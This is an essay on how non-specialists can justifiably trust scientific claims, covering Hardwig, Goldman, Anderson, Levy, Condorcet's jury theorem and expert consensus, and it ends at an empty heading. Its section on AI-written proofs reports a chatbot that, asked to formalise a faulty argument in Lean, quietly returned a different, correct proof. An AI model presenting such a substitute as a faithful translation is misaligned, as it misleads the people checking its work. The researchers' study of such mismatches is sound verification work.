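# Public trust in scientific claims that only specialists can check

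## Why most people must take scientific claims on trust

Most people learn of scientific claims through testimony, which means their reason to believe a claim is that someone else has stated it. A specialist on a claim is someone with the training and access needed to check it. Everyone else is a non-specialist, including ministers, journalists and most scientists, since a specialist in one field is a non-specialist in nearly all the others. Philosophers, historians and survey researchers have studied how non-specialists come to believe such claims, when they are right to believe them, and what happens when the claims turn out to be false.

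Nearly every adult believes that smoking causes lung cancer, but hardly any could show it. Knowing a smoker who died of the disease, or one who lived to ninety, doesn't settle the matter, because the claim is about rates in large groups. In 1951 the epidemiologists Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill began following some 40,000 British doctors to compare the death rates of smokers and non-smokers. Anyone checking their result has to trust that the doctors reported their habits honestly, and that the physicians who certified each cause of death, the registry clerks, and whoever did the arithmetic all did their work properly. They also have to rely on other statisticians to say whether some hidden difference between the groups could have produced the gap. Repeating the study would mean trusting thousands of other people instead. A chapter in the National Academies' *Society's Choices* (1995)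 makes the same point about the role of DNA in heredity and the structure of benzene, and includes scientists in the public that takes such things on faith.

Non-specialists can check some scientific claims more fully than others on their own. Anyone with a freezer can test whether ice floats. Hardly anyone can follow the calculations behind an eclipse forecast, but everyone can see whether the eclipse happens as predicted. Astronomers published the path of the total solar eclipse of 12 August 2026 decades ahead, and people along that path in Spain could check the forecast against their watches. Such outcomes give astronomers a track record, but how far a good record on eclipses supports their claims about the age of the universe is a separate question. A non-specialist cannot check the age of the universe directly or by waiting for an outcome. The same is true of the claim that a reactor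 will have a severe accident less than once in a hundred thousand years and, for any one person, of the claim about smoking.

### Hardwig's argument

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) listed beliefs for which he admitted he had no evidence, starting with the belief that smoking causes lung cancer. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of them, but not for all of them, because "intellect is too small and life too short."

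Suppose that A has evidence for a claim. B has none, but has good reason to think that A has carried out the inquiry needed to get it. Hardwig argued that B then has good reason to believe the claim, even if B could never learn to do the inquiry, cannot judge A's evidence, and would not understand it if A explained it. He called this epistemic dependence, which means having good reason to believe something only because others have the evidence for it. One reason to accept this kind of justification is that people in a complex society together know far more than any of them can check. If only first-hand evidence could justify a belief, people would become less rational as their society learned more.

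Hardwig's argument is weakest where he further claims that B's reason is no evidence for p. He said the case for p grows no stronger when B finds out about A, but for B it surely does. If A is usually right about such things, A's word makes p more probable to anyone who hears it. Hardwig anticipated this objection and, in a footnote, retreated to the weaker claim that B's reasons depend logically on A's. Most of his argument needs only this weaker claim. A chain of people vouching for one another still has to end with somebody who has the evidence.

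Hardwig concluded that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. A patient who reads up on an illness and overrules the cardiologist replaces a better-informed opinion with a worse one. The patient can ask other doctors about the cardiologist, but then has to trust those doctors too. Hardwig left laypeople one kind of objection that needs no training: the expert may have a stake in the answer, be lying, or be covering for colleagues. These suspicions matter more to a layperson than to the expert's peers, who can test the argument and catch the bias themselves.

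Specialists also have to take much of their own work on trust. Hardwig's example was a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, which reported how often a beam of photons produced charmed particles, which are short-lived and rare. William Bugg, one of the authors, told him that it took about 50 person-years to build and improve the equipment and perhaps 50 more to collect the data, and that five groups in different places then examined more than two million photographs to isolate 47 events. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. All were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to theory that the result might require.

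Hardwig offered two answers to the question of who knows what the paper reports, and left the choice to the reader. Either a person can know something "vicariously", without having the evidence or perhaps even understanding it, or the knower is the whole community rather than any single member. In *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), he argued that because collaborators cannot check each other's work, the soundness of a result depends on their character, meaning whether each of them is truthful, careful and aware of the limits of their own competence. Replication offers less protection than its reputation suggests, since scientists seldom repeat an experiment unless it is important and something about it looks wrong.

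### Whether a hearer needs grounds for belief

Hardwig's B needs good reasons to trust A. Philosophers have disagreed since the eighteenth century about whether hearers in general need such reasons. David Hume, in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), held that people believe witnesses because experience has taught them that reports usually match the facts. On this view, testimony has no authority of its own, and a hearer without such experience should not believe it. Elizabeth Fricker, in "Against Gullibility" (1994), turned this into a demand that people could meet. She held that a hearer should watch the speaker for signs of insincerity or incompetence, and believe only a speaker who shows none.

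Hume held that hearers trust reports because they have experience of reports matching the facts. His contemporary Thomas Reid thought that nobody could start out that way. In *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), Reid held that people are naturally disposed to tell the truth and to believe what they hear. The second disposition is strongest in children, who would otherwise learn almost nothing. C. A. J. Coady, in *Testimony* (1992), turned this into a direct objection to Hume. Most of the experience Hume appeals to is other people's, and the hearer knows of it through their reports. What any one person has compared first-hand is far too small a sample to support everything that person believes. It is therefore better to say that hearers may believe what they are told unless they have some reason to doubt it.

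Coady seems right about testimony as a whole. His argument gives less support to believing a particular disputed scientific claim, because a default right to believe lapses once there is reason for doubt, and disagreement between specialists is such a reason. Fricker's monitoring is also limited here, because a lay hearer can notice that a speaker is evasive but not that the speaker chose the wrong control group. For the claims people argue about most, both views therefore require grounds to think the speaker competent and honest, which the hearer has to find without the speaker's training.

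### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

In "Trust and Antitrust" (1986), Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance, such as relying on a clock. To trust someone, on her account, is to depend on that person's good will, and so to be open to betrayal. Kant's neighbours could tell the time by his daily walk. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have wronged them, because he had never agreed to keep time for them. Similarly, a forecaster who misses a storm has disappointed people without wronging them. But a drug company that hides an unfavourable trial has wronged its patients, including those who came to no harm.

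A speaker is trustworthy on a matter if they are competent, honest and well-intentioned about it, whether or not their audience trusts them. In *Hinge trust*, Coliva (2025) names sincerity and knowledge as the marks of trustworthiness, but good intentions also matter, because a sincere and knowledgeable adviser can still leave out the one thing the hearer needed. People can trust an untrustworthy speaker or distrust a trustworthy one, so more trust is an improvement only when it goes to people who deserve it. Many parents trusted Andrew Wakefield, whose 1998 paper linking a childhood vaccine to autism was retracted by *The Lancet* in 2010. In the 1840s, many of Ignaz Semmelweis's fellow doctors distrusted him when he told them, correctly, that washing their hands would prevent childbed fever.

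### From a gentleman's word to published numbers

The early Royal Society, founded in London in 1660, took as its motto *Nullius in verba*, roughly "take nobody's word for it". The historian Steven Shapin, in *A Social History of Truth* (1994), described how much its fellows still relied on other people's word. Few of them could build an air pump like Robert Boyle's, and fewer could travel to check what travellers reported. They used the rules of polite society to decide whose reports to accept. A gentleman had an independent income, so people assumed he had no master to please and no motive to lie, and doubting his word was an insult. It made some sense to prefer witnesses with nothing to gain, but the fellows used rank to judge who those witnesses were. The paid assistants who worked Boyle's apparatus, and often made the observations, lacked that rank and mostly go unnamed in his reports.

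When scientists were a small circle who knew of one another, they could judge whom to trust by reputation. As science grew into a paid profession full of strangers, they came to rely partly on degrees and posts, and journals began sending papers to referees. A degree shows that its holder once satisfied other specialists. A referee reads a paper closely but rarely repeats the research.

Theodore Porter's *Trust in Numbers* (1995) argues that officials and engineers turn to strict rules of calculation mainly when outsiders distrust their judgment. The US Army Corps of Engineers made its cost–benefit analysis of dams increasingly formal under pressure from rival agencies and other opponents, whereas an elite secure in its position could keep using discretion. A fixed rule leaves less room for favouritism, so a stranger can accept the resulting figure without knowing who calculated it. The stranger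 must still trust that the rule measures the right thing and that it was applied as stated.

### When specialists struggle to check

Mathematical proofs can be hard even for specialists to check, although they should be easier to check than other scientific claims because all the evidence is on the page. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, written largely by an AI model that it had not made public. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two needed. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) cites Melissa Lee of Monash University, who said a colleague could not understand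 the paper on one of his favourite problems. People following the news got conflicting accounts of whether mathematicians had backed the results. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* described them as confirmed by an advisory group of mathematicians, while IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that the same group had not endorsed them.

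Some of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which an author writes out a theorem and its proof in enough detail for a computer to check every step against the rules of logic. Mathematicians were using Lean before AI models could produce research. Quanta Magazine (2021) reported that Peter Scholze, who thought one of his theorems might be his most important but was not entirely sure of the proof, publicly backed an effort to check it in Lean. When a proof passes, nobody has to trust the author's honesty or the referee's stamina for the steps between its assumptions and its conclusion. In Baier's terms, mathematicians rely on the program rather than trust it, much as Kant's neighbours relied on his regular walk.

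They still have to trust people about other things, above all about whether the formal statement says what its title claims. A file headed "Riemann hypothesis" could define its terms wrongly, pass every test and prove something trivial. A case from November shows what ruling this out involves. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had made with the company's model Claude. It ran to 17 million lines of Lean. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers certified it a day later on four grounds:

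- Specialists had already vetted the formal statement, which comes from Mathlib, Lean's shared library.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools had matched the theorem in Alpöge's files to the statement in Mathlib.
- Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, had accepted the proof.

Andrew Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed that the proof relies only on three standard axioms. He ran his checks with Claude Code, made by the same company as the model behind the proof, so it matters that other people ran theirs separately.

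A Lean check also doesn't verify the version of the proof that people read. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof relied on the wrong factorisation, (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0. When asked to put this argument into Lean, the chatbot returned a different proof that used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and that proof passed. The three mathematicians found a subtler mismatch in OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. One estimate in the written paper needs control of four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean version needs five and is therefore weaker. They do not say that the written proof is wrong, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that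 Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem. The gap matters to a mathematician who wants to reuse the estimate, but not to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true.

The Riemann proof also fits poorly with Hardwig's account, in which the chain of vouching ends with a person who has the evidence. James Maynard, a Fields Medal winner, noted in IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no human yet fully understands the proof. The people at the end of this chain can vouch for the statement and the checkers, and they have good reason to believe the theorem, but none can yet fully explain why it is true.

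Most of the main results in the 722 manuscripts have less support than that. By late November, according to Infobae, about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, and OpenAI had corrected further papers whose errors invalidated their conclusions. Sutherland expected most of the results to be right or repairable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worried about the majority of results, which had no Lean proof. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems its model had failed to solve, which number in the thousands by the company's own count, so that outsiders could see how selective the release was. Meanwhile, other mathematicians have begun to build on the released work. In 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of a *Financial Times* report, the number theorist Dongryul Kim says that OpenAI's October proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous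 problem in geometry, has spared him a good deal of technical work. Nobody has finished checking that proof, and Kim does not know whether anyone understands it.

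## How a non-specialist can judge which expert to believe

Mathematicians can wait for someone to finish checking the Hodge proof before they rely on it. A juror has to choose between two contradictory expert witnesses by the end of the trial, and a patient whose doctors disagree about an operation may have even less time. Hardwig had described a layperson's trust in an expert as at least partly blind. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked whether this trust has to be blind, or whether a non-specialist can have good reasons to believe one expert over another without becoming an expert.

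Goldman called a statement esoteric for people who lack the training or access to find out whether it is true, and exoteric for people who can find out. Most of what an expert says in support of a disputed conclusion is esoteric to a lay audience, and so is how strongly the evidence supports that conclusion. But an esoteric statement can become exoteric, as the eclipse forecast did for people in Spain on the day of the eclipse. Many facts about experts, such as where they work and who pays them, are exoteric from the start. Jurors can therefore have reasons to think one expert's case is better than a rival's, even when they lack that expert's reasons for the conclusion.

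### How much a speaker's word is worth

Goldman used probability theory to work out when another person's opinion should change a hearer's mind. The likelihood ratio of a statement is the probability that the speaker would make it if the claim were true, divided by the probability that they would make it if the claim were false. The hearer should multiply their earlier odds for the claim by this ratio to get their new odds.

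Suppose that a region has 100 safe factories and 100 unsafe ones, and a resident does not know which kind is on her street. An adviser calls 95 of the safe factories safe, but also 10 of the unsafe ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 9.5. Of the 105 factories the adviser calls safe, 95 are, so the adviser's assurance raises the probability that the resident's factory is safe from 50% to about 90%. The company's spokesman calls 99 of the safe factories safe, but also 90 of the unsafe ones, which gives a ratio of only 1.1. Of the 189 factories he calls safe, 99 are, so his assurance raises the probability to only about 52%. He rarely calls a safe factory unsafe, but his assurance is weak evidence because he also calls most of the unsafe factories safe.

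Suppose the spokesman says that the factory is unsafe. He says this of only one safe factory and ten unsafe ones, so the probability that it is unsafe rises to about 91%. The adviser's warning would raise it to about 95%. Although his reassurances are almost no evidence of safety, his warning is almost as good as hers because he has every reason to keep quiet and would seldom call a safe factory unsafe. This is why a statement against the speaker's own interest can be strong evidence. American courts admit some second-hand statements on similar grounds. But the hearer has to identify the interest correctly. For example, a general who seems to admit a failure by saying that the army is too weak may be asking for a larger budget.

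The starting odds also matter. If only one factory in ten were safe, the adviser's verdict of "safe" would raise the probability that this one is safe from 10% to about 51%, and the resident might still want to move.

In practice, the resident doesn't have these percentages, so she has to judge whether the speaker is more like the adviser or the spokesman. A speaker's ratio can be low because of incompetence as well as bias.

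### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Goldman listed five things a non-specialist could use to judge experts: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of the experts (including their credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

An audience at a debate can see whether an expert answers a point, but usually can't tell whether the answer is correct. Goldman thought that an expert who answers every point, while her opponent keeps letting points go, probably knows the subject better. He gave less weight to speed and fluency, because a well-coached witness can have both. The philosopher Neil Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts that even the rebuttals are much help. People who argue against climate science for a living have a smooth answer to everything, and Levy expects them to outperform genuine experts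 unless the experts are skilled debaters too. He seems right about staged debates. If impostors practise more than researchers do and so win more often, winning is slight evidence that the debater isn't an expert.

Surveys of experts and statements by scientific academies show how many other experts take each side, but the count can mislead when those experts have not judged the claim for themselves. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose disciples believe whatever he believes. Their agreement adds no evidence that he is right, even if there are a thousand of them.

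Degrees, posts and prizes are the easiest evidence to look up, but they are only as reliable as the judgment of the experts who awarded them. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued in 1994 that the expertise of mental health professionals was in serious doubt despite their credentials. In long disputes, both sides tend to have impressive credentials. Levy gives the example of Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, who allied himself with campaigners casting doubt on climate science.

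An expert's credentials may also cover only part of their advice. In *What Do Experts Know?*, Fileva thinks that training and professional standing are a layperson's best guide, but she was writing in April 2020, when epidemiologists were recommending lockdowns. They knew how isolation would slow the virus, but had no special knowledge of what it would do to the economy or to people who lived alone, or of how to weigh those harms against the lives it might save. Even if every epidemiologist had agreed on a lockdown, part of their advice would have been non-expert opinion.

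If one expert has a stake in the answer and the other has none, Goldman thought that a hearer who knows nothing else should prefer the one without. An expert with a stake need not be lying, since a witness who makes her living by testifying for defendants may sincerely come to see the evidence their way. Goldman also cites a 1999 study in which Mark Friedberg and colleagues compared economic analyses of new cancer drugs. Of the analyses sponsored by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap doesn't show how much of this was bias, because companies may have commissioned analyses mainly of drugs they expected to do well, in which case many of the favourable results could be right.

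Accusations of bias usually go both ways. Climate sceptics reply that scientists have to agree with their colleagues to get grants and prestige. Levy thinks the pressures on the two sides are unequal, but that it takes expertise to show this. Research funded by an interested party can also be accurate. The tobacco industry, for example, funded research on real but very rare causes of lung cancer other than smoking. Goldman worried most about a bias that a whole field shares. Researchers who compete with neighbouring fields for funds may all overstate their evidence to outsiders, so an outsider who asks one of them about another won't learn of the bias.

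Goldman thought that a track record, such as astronomers' record of predicting eclipses, might be the best of the five kinds of evidence. Repeated successes are unlikely to be luck when each question has many possible answers, as when a doctor picks one medicine out of thousands and patient after patient recovers. Experts with proven records can train others or vouch for them, so a few direct checks can support trust in a much larger group.

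Most disputes don't come with such a record. A juror cannot look one up during the trial. Grundmann's chapter *Experts* adds that historians and mathematicians don't make predictions of this kind, and that scientists test many of theirs in laboratories, where the public could not follow the results. Sometimes specialists cannot agree on what happened. Levy notes that some researchers have linked the 2008 recession to at least 10,000 extra suicides and more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths, while others find that overall mortality tends to fall in a recession. Even a visible success may not settle whether the expert's advice was right. A driver can tell that her new brake pads work, but not whether the mechanic was right that she needed them.

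A high percentage of correct statements can make a speaker seem more reliable than he is. If 95% of the factories in the region were safe, about 95% of the spokesman's reassurances would prove right, but the resident would still learn almost nothing from them. To distinguish him from the adviser, the resident would have to compare what each had said about the factories that turned out to be unsafe.

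### Anderson's criteria

In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), Elizabeth Anderson was much more optimistic than Goldman. She argued that citizens don't need to assess the science behind a policy if they can find out what trustworthy scientists agree on. Using global warming as her test case, she called finding this out "easy for anyone of ordinary education with access to the Web".

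The Norwegian journalist Jon Kåre Time (2025), in *How to think about journalism in a world of experts*, a paper for the Reuters Institute in Oxford, sets out her criteria for reporters. They cover three things:

- **Expertise.** Anderson ranks speakers on a ladder. Laypeople stand at the bottom, people with training in related fields come higher, then active researchers whom colleagues often cite, and at the top the leaders of the field.
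- **Honesty.** The citizen looks for conflicts of interest and for a history of plagiarism, fraud, cherry-picked data or quotation out of context.
- **Responsiveness to evidence.** The citizen looks at what the speaker does with an objection, and whether the speaker lets other specialists review the work.

Where specialists have not reached a consensus, she advises laypeople to suspend judgment.

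Anderson illustrates responsiveness with a denier of evolution who says that no fossils link one species to another. A palaeontologist names a series of them, from a four-legged land animal to the modern whale, and the denier repeats the claim. A listener who knows no palaeontology can still notice that the denier hasn't replied to the evidence. Responsiveness is a safer guide than polish, because a speaker fails this test only by doing something plainly unreasonable.

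Grundmann points out that signs of dishonesty or bias are grounds for not following a speaker, but plenty of honest and impartial people know nothing about the subject, so the absence of such signs is little evidence of expertise. These tests can also count against the wrong person. Time cites the philosopher K. R. Harris, who observes that promoters of alternative medicine are good at appearing brave and open-minded, while real experts may refuse to debate creationists. Even very distinguished scientists can be unreliable. Luc Montagnier, who shared a Nobel Prize in 2008 for the discovery of HIV, later supported homeopathy and the idea that vaccines cause autism.

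Anderson knew that many people still rejected the consensus on climate change. She thought the criteria for judging experts work but too few people apply them. She attributed the rejection to people's political values, the effort of looking things up, and journalists who gave unreliable sources equal coverage.

### When it takes an expert to apply the criteria

Levy thinks most people already apply these criteria. Climate sceptics also care about credentials, but they respect the ones issued or endorsed by institutions they trust. In his view, the criteria help people extend trust from sources they already rely on to new ones, but people can't use them to check whether those first sources deserved it. Someone who starts with reputable universities and journals will find good experts this way, but an equally conscientious person who starts with a bad source can end up with bad ones.

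A non-specialist who starts out wrong would have to find out whether scientists reached their consensus independently, or whether grants distorted the field, to correct the mistake. Levy argues that these are questions for specialists. Philosophers call it "epistemic trespassing" when experts judge a field outside their own, and they regard such judgments as unreliable. If a virologist is a poor judge of economics, someone trained in neither subject is unlikely to do better at deciding between a virologist and an economist.

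Judging experts is hardest in fields where only experts can recognise other experts, which C. Thi Nguyen calls "cognitive islands" in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*. A field is an island if outsiders have no test of expertise they can apply themselves, and if it has no link to another field where they do. Morality and art are plausible examples. People with poor judgment in such a field may well choose a poor guide, who then confirms their mistakes and makes their next choice worse. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber, but he thinks outsiders can sometimes find a good expert on an island.

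Much of natural science is linked to things the public can see working. Cosmologists use general relativity to estimate the age of the universe, and engineers have to allow for the same theory to keep satellite navigation accurate, so anyone who has used a phone to find a street has seen part of the theory succeed. Such links support a theory better than they support a particular use of it, so accurate navigation is not evidence that cosmologists have made the right assumptions about the early universe.

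### The German dispute over nitrogen oxides

Grundmann tested his own advice on a dispute about nitrogen oxides, gases found in diesel exhaust. In 2018 Germans were debating whether to ban diesel cars from cities to meet the EU's limit of 40 micrograms per cubic metre. At the end of that year the German Society for Pneumology, the professional body of the country's lung specialists, published a position paper based on some 400 studies. The society concluded that the gases harm old and ill people even below the limit.

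Dieter Köhler, a lung specialist, wrote a reply that 113 other people signed, most of them doctors. He argued that smokers breathe in concentrations a million times higher, and that if small breaches of the limit were toxic, regular smokers would be dead within months. He also accused the epidemiologists of confusing correlation with causation. On 27 January 2019 he faced one of them, Heinz-Erich Wichmann, on the television talk show *Anne Will*. Both men were professors. Köhler was quick and sharp and seemed to have common sense on his side, while Wichmann awkwardly cited numbers and studies. The programme left its audience baffled.

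Grundmann thinks a few minutes on Wikipedia would have been enough to decide whether to trust Wichmann or Köhler. Wichmann was doing research on the toxic effects of nitrogen oxides, and the overwhelming majority of scientific experts shared his view. Köhler had run a hospital and written a textbook, but had never worked on these gases. Unless there are signs that a field has stopped functioning properly, Grundmann advises treating its working scientists as experts in a minimal sense and going by what most of them agree on.

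The choice was harder than he makes it sound. Köhler was a former president of the society whose paper he was attacking, so he would rank high on Anderson's ladder. To discount him, viewers had to realise that epidemiologists, who compare illness and death across whole populations, were better placed to answer the question than doctors who treat lungs. Levy would say that realising this already takes expertise. But viewers did not have to work it out alone, because the lung specialists' own society had sided with Wichmann. Köhler's case also had an exoteric part, his sums about smokers. A few weeks later the newspaper *taz* checked them and found mistakes, which he admitted.

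Viewers who made the effort could therefore have found the better-supported view, provided they already trusted Wikipedia and the scientific societies. Levy's argument holds for viewers who did not trust them. It is less damaging to Goldman, who asked only whether a non-specialist can be justified in giving one expert somewhat more credence than the other. Even an unreliable sign of expertise can be useful. If real experts show a sign twice as often as impostors do (a likelihood ratio of two), three independent signs of that strength would raise the probability that someone is a real expert from 50% to about 89%.

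Levy also takes his examples from disputes that have lasted. He notes that disputes tend not to last when the records are public and easy to understand, so those that remain are the ones in which the criteria have worked least well, often because someone has tried to defeat them. He proposes spending less effort on advising individuals and more on making the visible signs of expertise match actual expertise. Trade associations and government rules once did something similar for buyers who could no longer know their sellers personally.

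### How journalists choose experts

Most people who watch a talk show don't look anything up, and rely on an editor to have chosen the guests sensibly. Time cites a 2013 comparison of news in nine countries in which experts made up 26% of the sources online, 19% in print and 10% on television. Reporters often cannot check what these experts tell them. They usually quote the expert accurately and leave the expert to answer for the claim, which doesn't help the reader tell whether it is true. Alfred Moore, a political philosopher, told Time that reporters can't stay neutral in this way, because they have already judged expertise when they decide whom to call.

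The sociologist Harry Collins thinks that non-specialists could judge better by learning how scientists publish. In 1999 South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, decided that pregnant women with HIV should not receive the antiviral drug AZT, and pointed to a large scientific literature on its dangers. A search of a medical database would have shown that most papers critical of the drug were out of date and that by then there were very few. One leading critic also claimed that nobody had ever proved HIV to exist. A reporter without medical training could have seen this with some idea of which journals and authors other scientists took seriously. Levy would point out that this is a kind of expertise, but a reporter can learn it once and use it on many subjects.

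In 2020, the journalism researcher Zvi Reich and two colleagues were cautiously optimistic about such rules of thumb, but Reich later told Time that they work only "arbitrarily". He now wants reporters to keep a "shadow board", a standing panel of specialists for each field they cover. Reporters would still have to choose the panel by the same fallible signs, but they would not be doing it on deadline. Unlike jurors, they would also see over a few years whose advice held up.

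## When agreement among experts is evidence

A reporter with a panel of specialists can also count how many of them agree. Agreement among eleven specialists can be much better evidence than one specialist's opinion, or hardly better, depending on how they reached their opinions. The French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet worked out the most favourable case in 1785.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

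Suppose three judges answer a yes-or-no question. Each is right 60% of the time, and a mistake by one makes a mistake by another no more or less likely. All three are right 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 21.6% of the time. The first two are right and the third is wrong 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 14.4% of the time. Any of the three could be the one who is wrong, so exactly two are right 3 × 14.4% = 43.2% of the time. The majority is therefore right 21.6% + 43.2% = 64.8% of the time, slightly more often than a single judge.

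For any odd number of judges n, each right with probability p, the calculation adds up every way of getting a correct majority:

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to k = n

Here k is the number of judges who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k judges out of n. With p = 0.6, a majority of 11 judges is right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. In groups of any size, 60% of the judges are right on average, but the actual share varies less in larger groups. Its standard deviation, which measures typical variation, is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 15 percentage points for 11 judges and 5 for 101. For a majority of 101 judges to be wrong, the share who are right has to fall from its average of 60% to below 50%, a drop of about two standard deviations.

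The theorem also implies that adding judges makes the verdict less likely to be right when the evidence misleads most people who look at it. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right only about 2% of the time.

Each of Condorcet's better judges has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If 97 of 100 such judges accept a claim and 3 reject it, the 3 rejections cancel 3 acceptances, leaving 94. The combined likelihood ratio is then 1.5 to the 94th power, which is more than ten thousand trillion. Nobody should become that sure of a scientific claim on hearing that 97 of 100 specialists accept it, because real specialists don't make their mistakes independently.

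### When experts share their mistakes

Specialists in a field study the same textbooks, use the same instruments and read one another's papers, so when one of them is wrong, the others are more likely to be wrong too. The correlation r between two specialists' errors measures this, from 0 if their errors are unrelated to 1 if they always make the same error.

The effect is easiest to calculate when specialists estimate a number and someone takes the average. Suppose that n estimates each have an error with variance v (the square of the standard deviation), and that every pair of errors has the same correlation r. The variance of the total error is nv, plus rv for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of specialists. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average, v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m independent estimates has variance v/m, so the two averages are equally precise when

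m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If specialists' errors have a correlation of only 0.1, 100 specialists provide about as much evidence as nine independent ones, and even 1,000 provide less than ten independent ones would. This calculation is only approximate for votes, but it implies that if each of 100 specialists is right 60% of the time, their majority would be right about 73% of the time, compared with 98% if their errors were independent.

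Errors also spread when people listen to one another. The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed in 1992 how this can lead sensible people to ignore their own evidence. Suppose Condorcet's judges announce their opinions one at a time. If the first two say yes, a third who privately leans towards no should still say yes, since two opinions outweigh one. Everyone after that should say yes too. Their agreement is right only about 69% of the time, however many judges join it.

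Goldman gives the extreme case of a guru whose disciples believe whatever he believes. Goldman held that a disciple's agreement adds evidence only if the disciple is more likely to agree with the guru when the guru is right than when he is wrong. If a disciple would agree regardless, his agreement has a likelihood ratio of one and adds no evidence.

David Coady (not C. A. J. Coady, who wrote *Testimony*) replied in "When Experts Disagree" (2006) that this is not true in general. People who know little about a subject may still be good at choosing whom to follow. If a thousand people each compared several gurus and picked the same one, their choice is some evidence that he is reliable. But it helps only a hearer who doesn't already know how reliable he is, and only if the thousand didn't pick him because he was popular.

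Jennifer Lackey, in "Disagreement and Belief Dependence" (2013), argued that experts who rely on a common source seldom follow it blindly. She said they watch it for errors and would drop it if they found any. In her view, anyone who would agree regardless is not using expertise and does not belong in a count of experts. Lackey is right that few scientists follow a colleague blindly. But even a correlation of 0.1, far weaker than blind following would produce, makes 100 opinions worth only about nine independent ones, so the number of experts still matters, but much less than it seems to.

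### When a consensus reflects knowledge

Scientists can agree on a claim because they share a bias or an opponent, whether or not the claim is true. In "When Is Consensus Knowledge Based?" (2013), the philosopher Boaz Miller argued that a non-specialist should trust a consensus when shared knowledge is the best explanation for it. He gave three conditions for this. The scientists should mean the same thing by their terms and apply the same standards of evidence, or their agreement may be only verbal. Several kinds of evidence should seem to support the conclusion. The scientists should also be socially diverse, for example in their politics and employers, so that no single interest or prejudice could explain the agreement.

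The historian Naomi Oreskes argues in *Why Trust Science?* (2019) that no single scientific method guarantees good results, and that claims deserve trust when they survive criticism from people with different backgrounds and assumptions. One of her examples is Edward Clarke, a Harvard physician who argued in 1873 that higher education would damage women's reproductive health. Hardly any of his colleagues were women. Mary Putnam Jacobi, a female physician, collected data from women and found little support for his view.

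The rejection of continental drift is a harder case for the view that expert agreement is evidence. In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single mass and then moved apart. He pointed to the matching coastlines of Africa and South America, and to rocks and fossils that continued from one to the other. Most American geologists and many European ones rejected the idea for some forty years. They changed their minds only in the 1960s, after magnetic surveys showed that new ocean floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outwards.

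Wegener's critics had reasons to doubt him, since he put the speed of continental drift about a hundred times too high and had no convincing account of what drove it. Oreskes, who wrote a history of the dispute, doubts that the missing mechanism was decisive. Geologists had accepted the ice ages without knowing their cause, and by the end of the 1920s the British geologist Arthur Holmes had suggested a plausible mechanism for drift, slow currents of hot rock beneath the crust. She thinks American geologists objected more to how Wegener worked. They believed in gathering facts and weighing several hypotheses, and they thought he was arguing for a theory he had already chosen.

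By Miller's conditions, the rejection of drift was weaker evidence than it looked. Geologists who rejected drift had to explain why the same land animals were found on both sides of an ocean, and many supposed that a land bridge had since sunk. But geophysicists had good evidence that continental rock is too light to sink into the ocean floor, so two parts of the case against Wegener conflicted. There was also less agreement abroad. Holmes defended drift in Britain, as did Alexander du Toit in South Africa, who had travelled to South America to compare the rocks. An American newspaper reader in 1930 was unlikely to notice the problem with land bridges, but could have learned that competent foreign geologists disagreed, which would have been reason enough to regard the question as open.

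Geologists' lack of social diversity would have been a poor warning by itself that they were wrong to reject continental drift. The doctors who correctly accepted that germs cause disease were about as alike in sex and class. Oreskes gives a good reason to expect a more diverse field to make fewer mistakes, but a non-specialist can't tell from a field's membership whether a particular consensus is mistaken. In the drift case, the differences that mattered were in people's training and which rocks they had seen.

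### How researchers counted agreement on climate change

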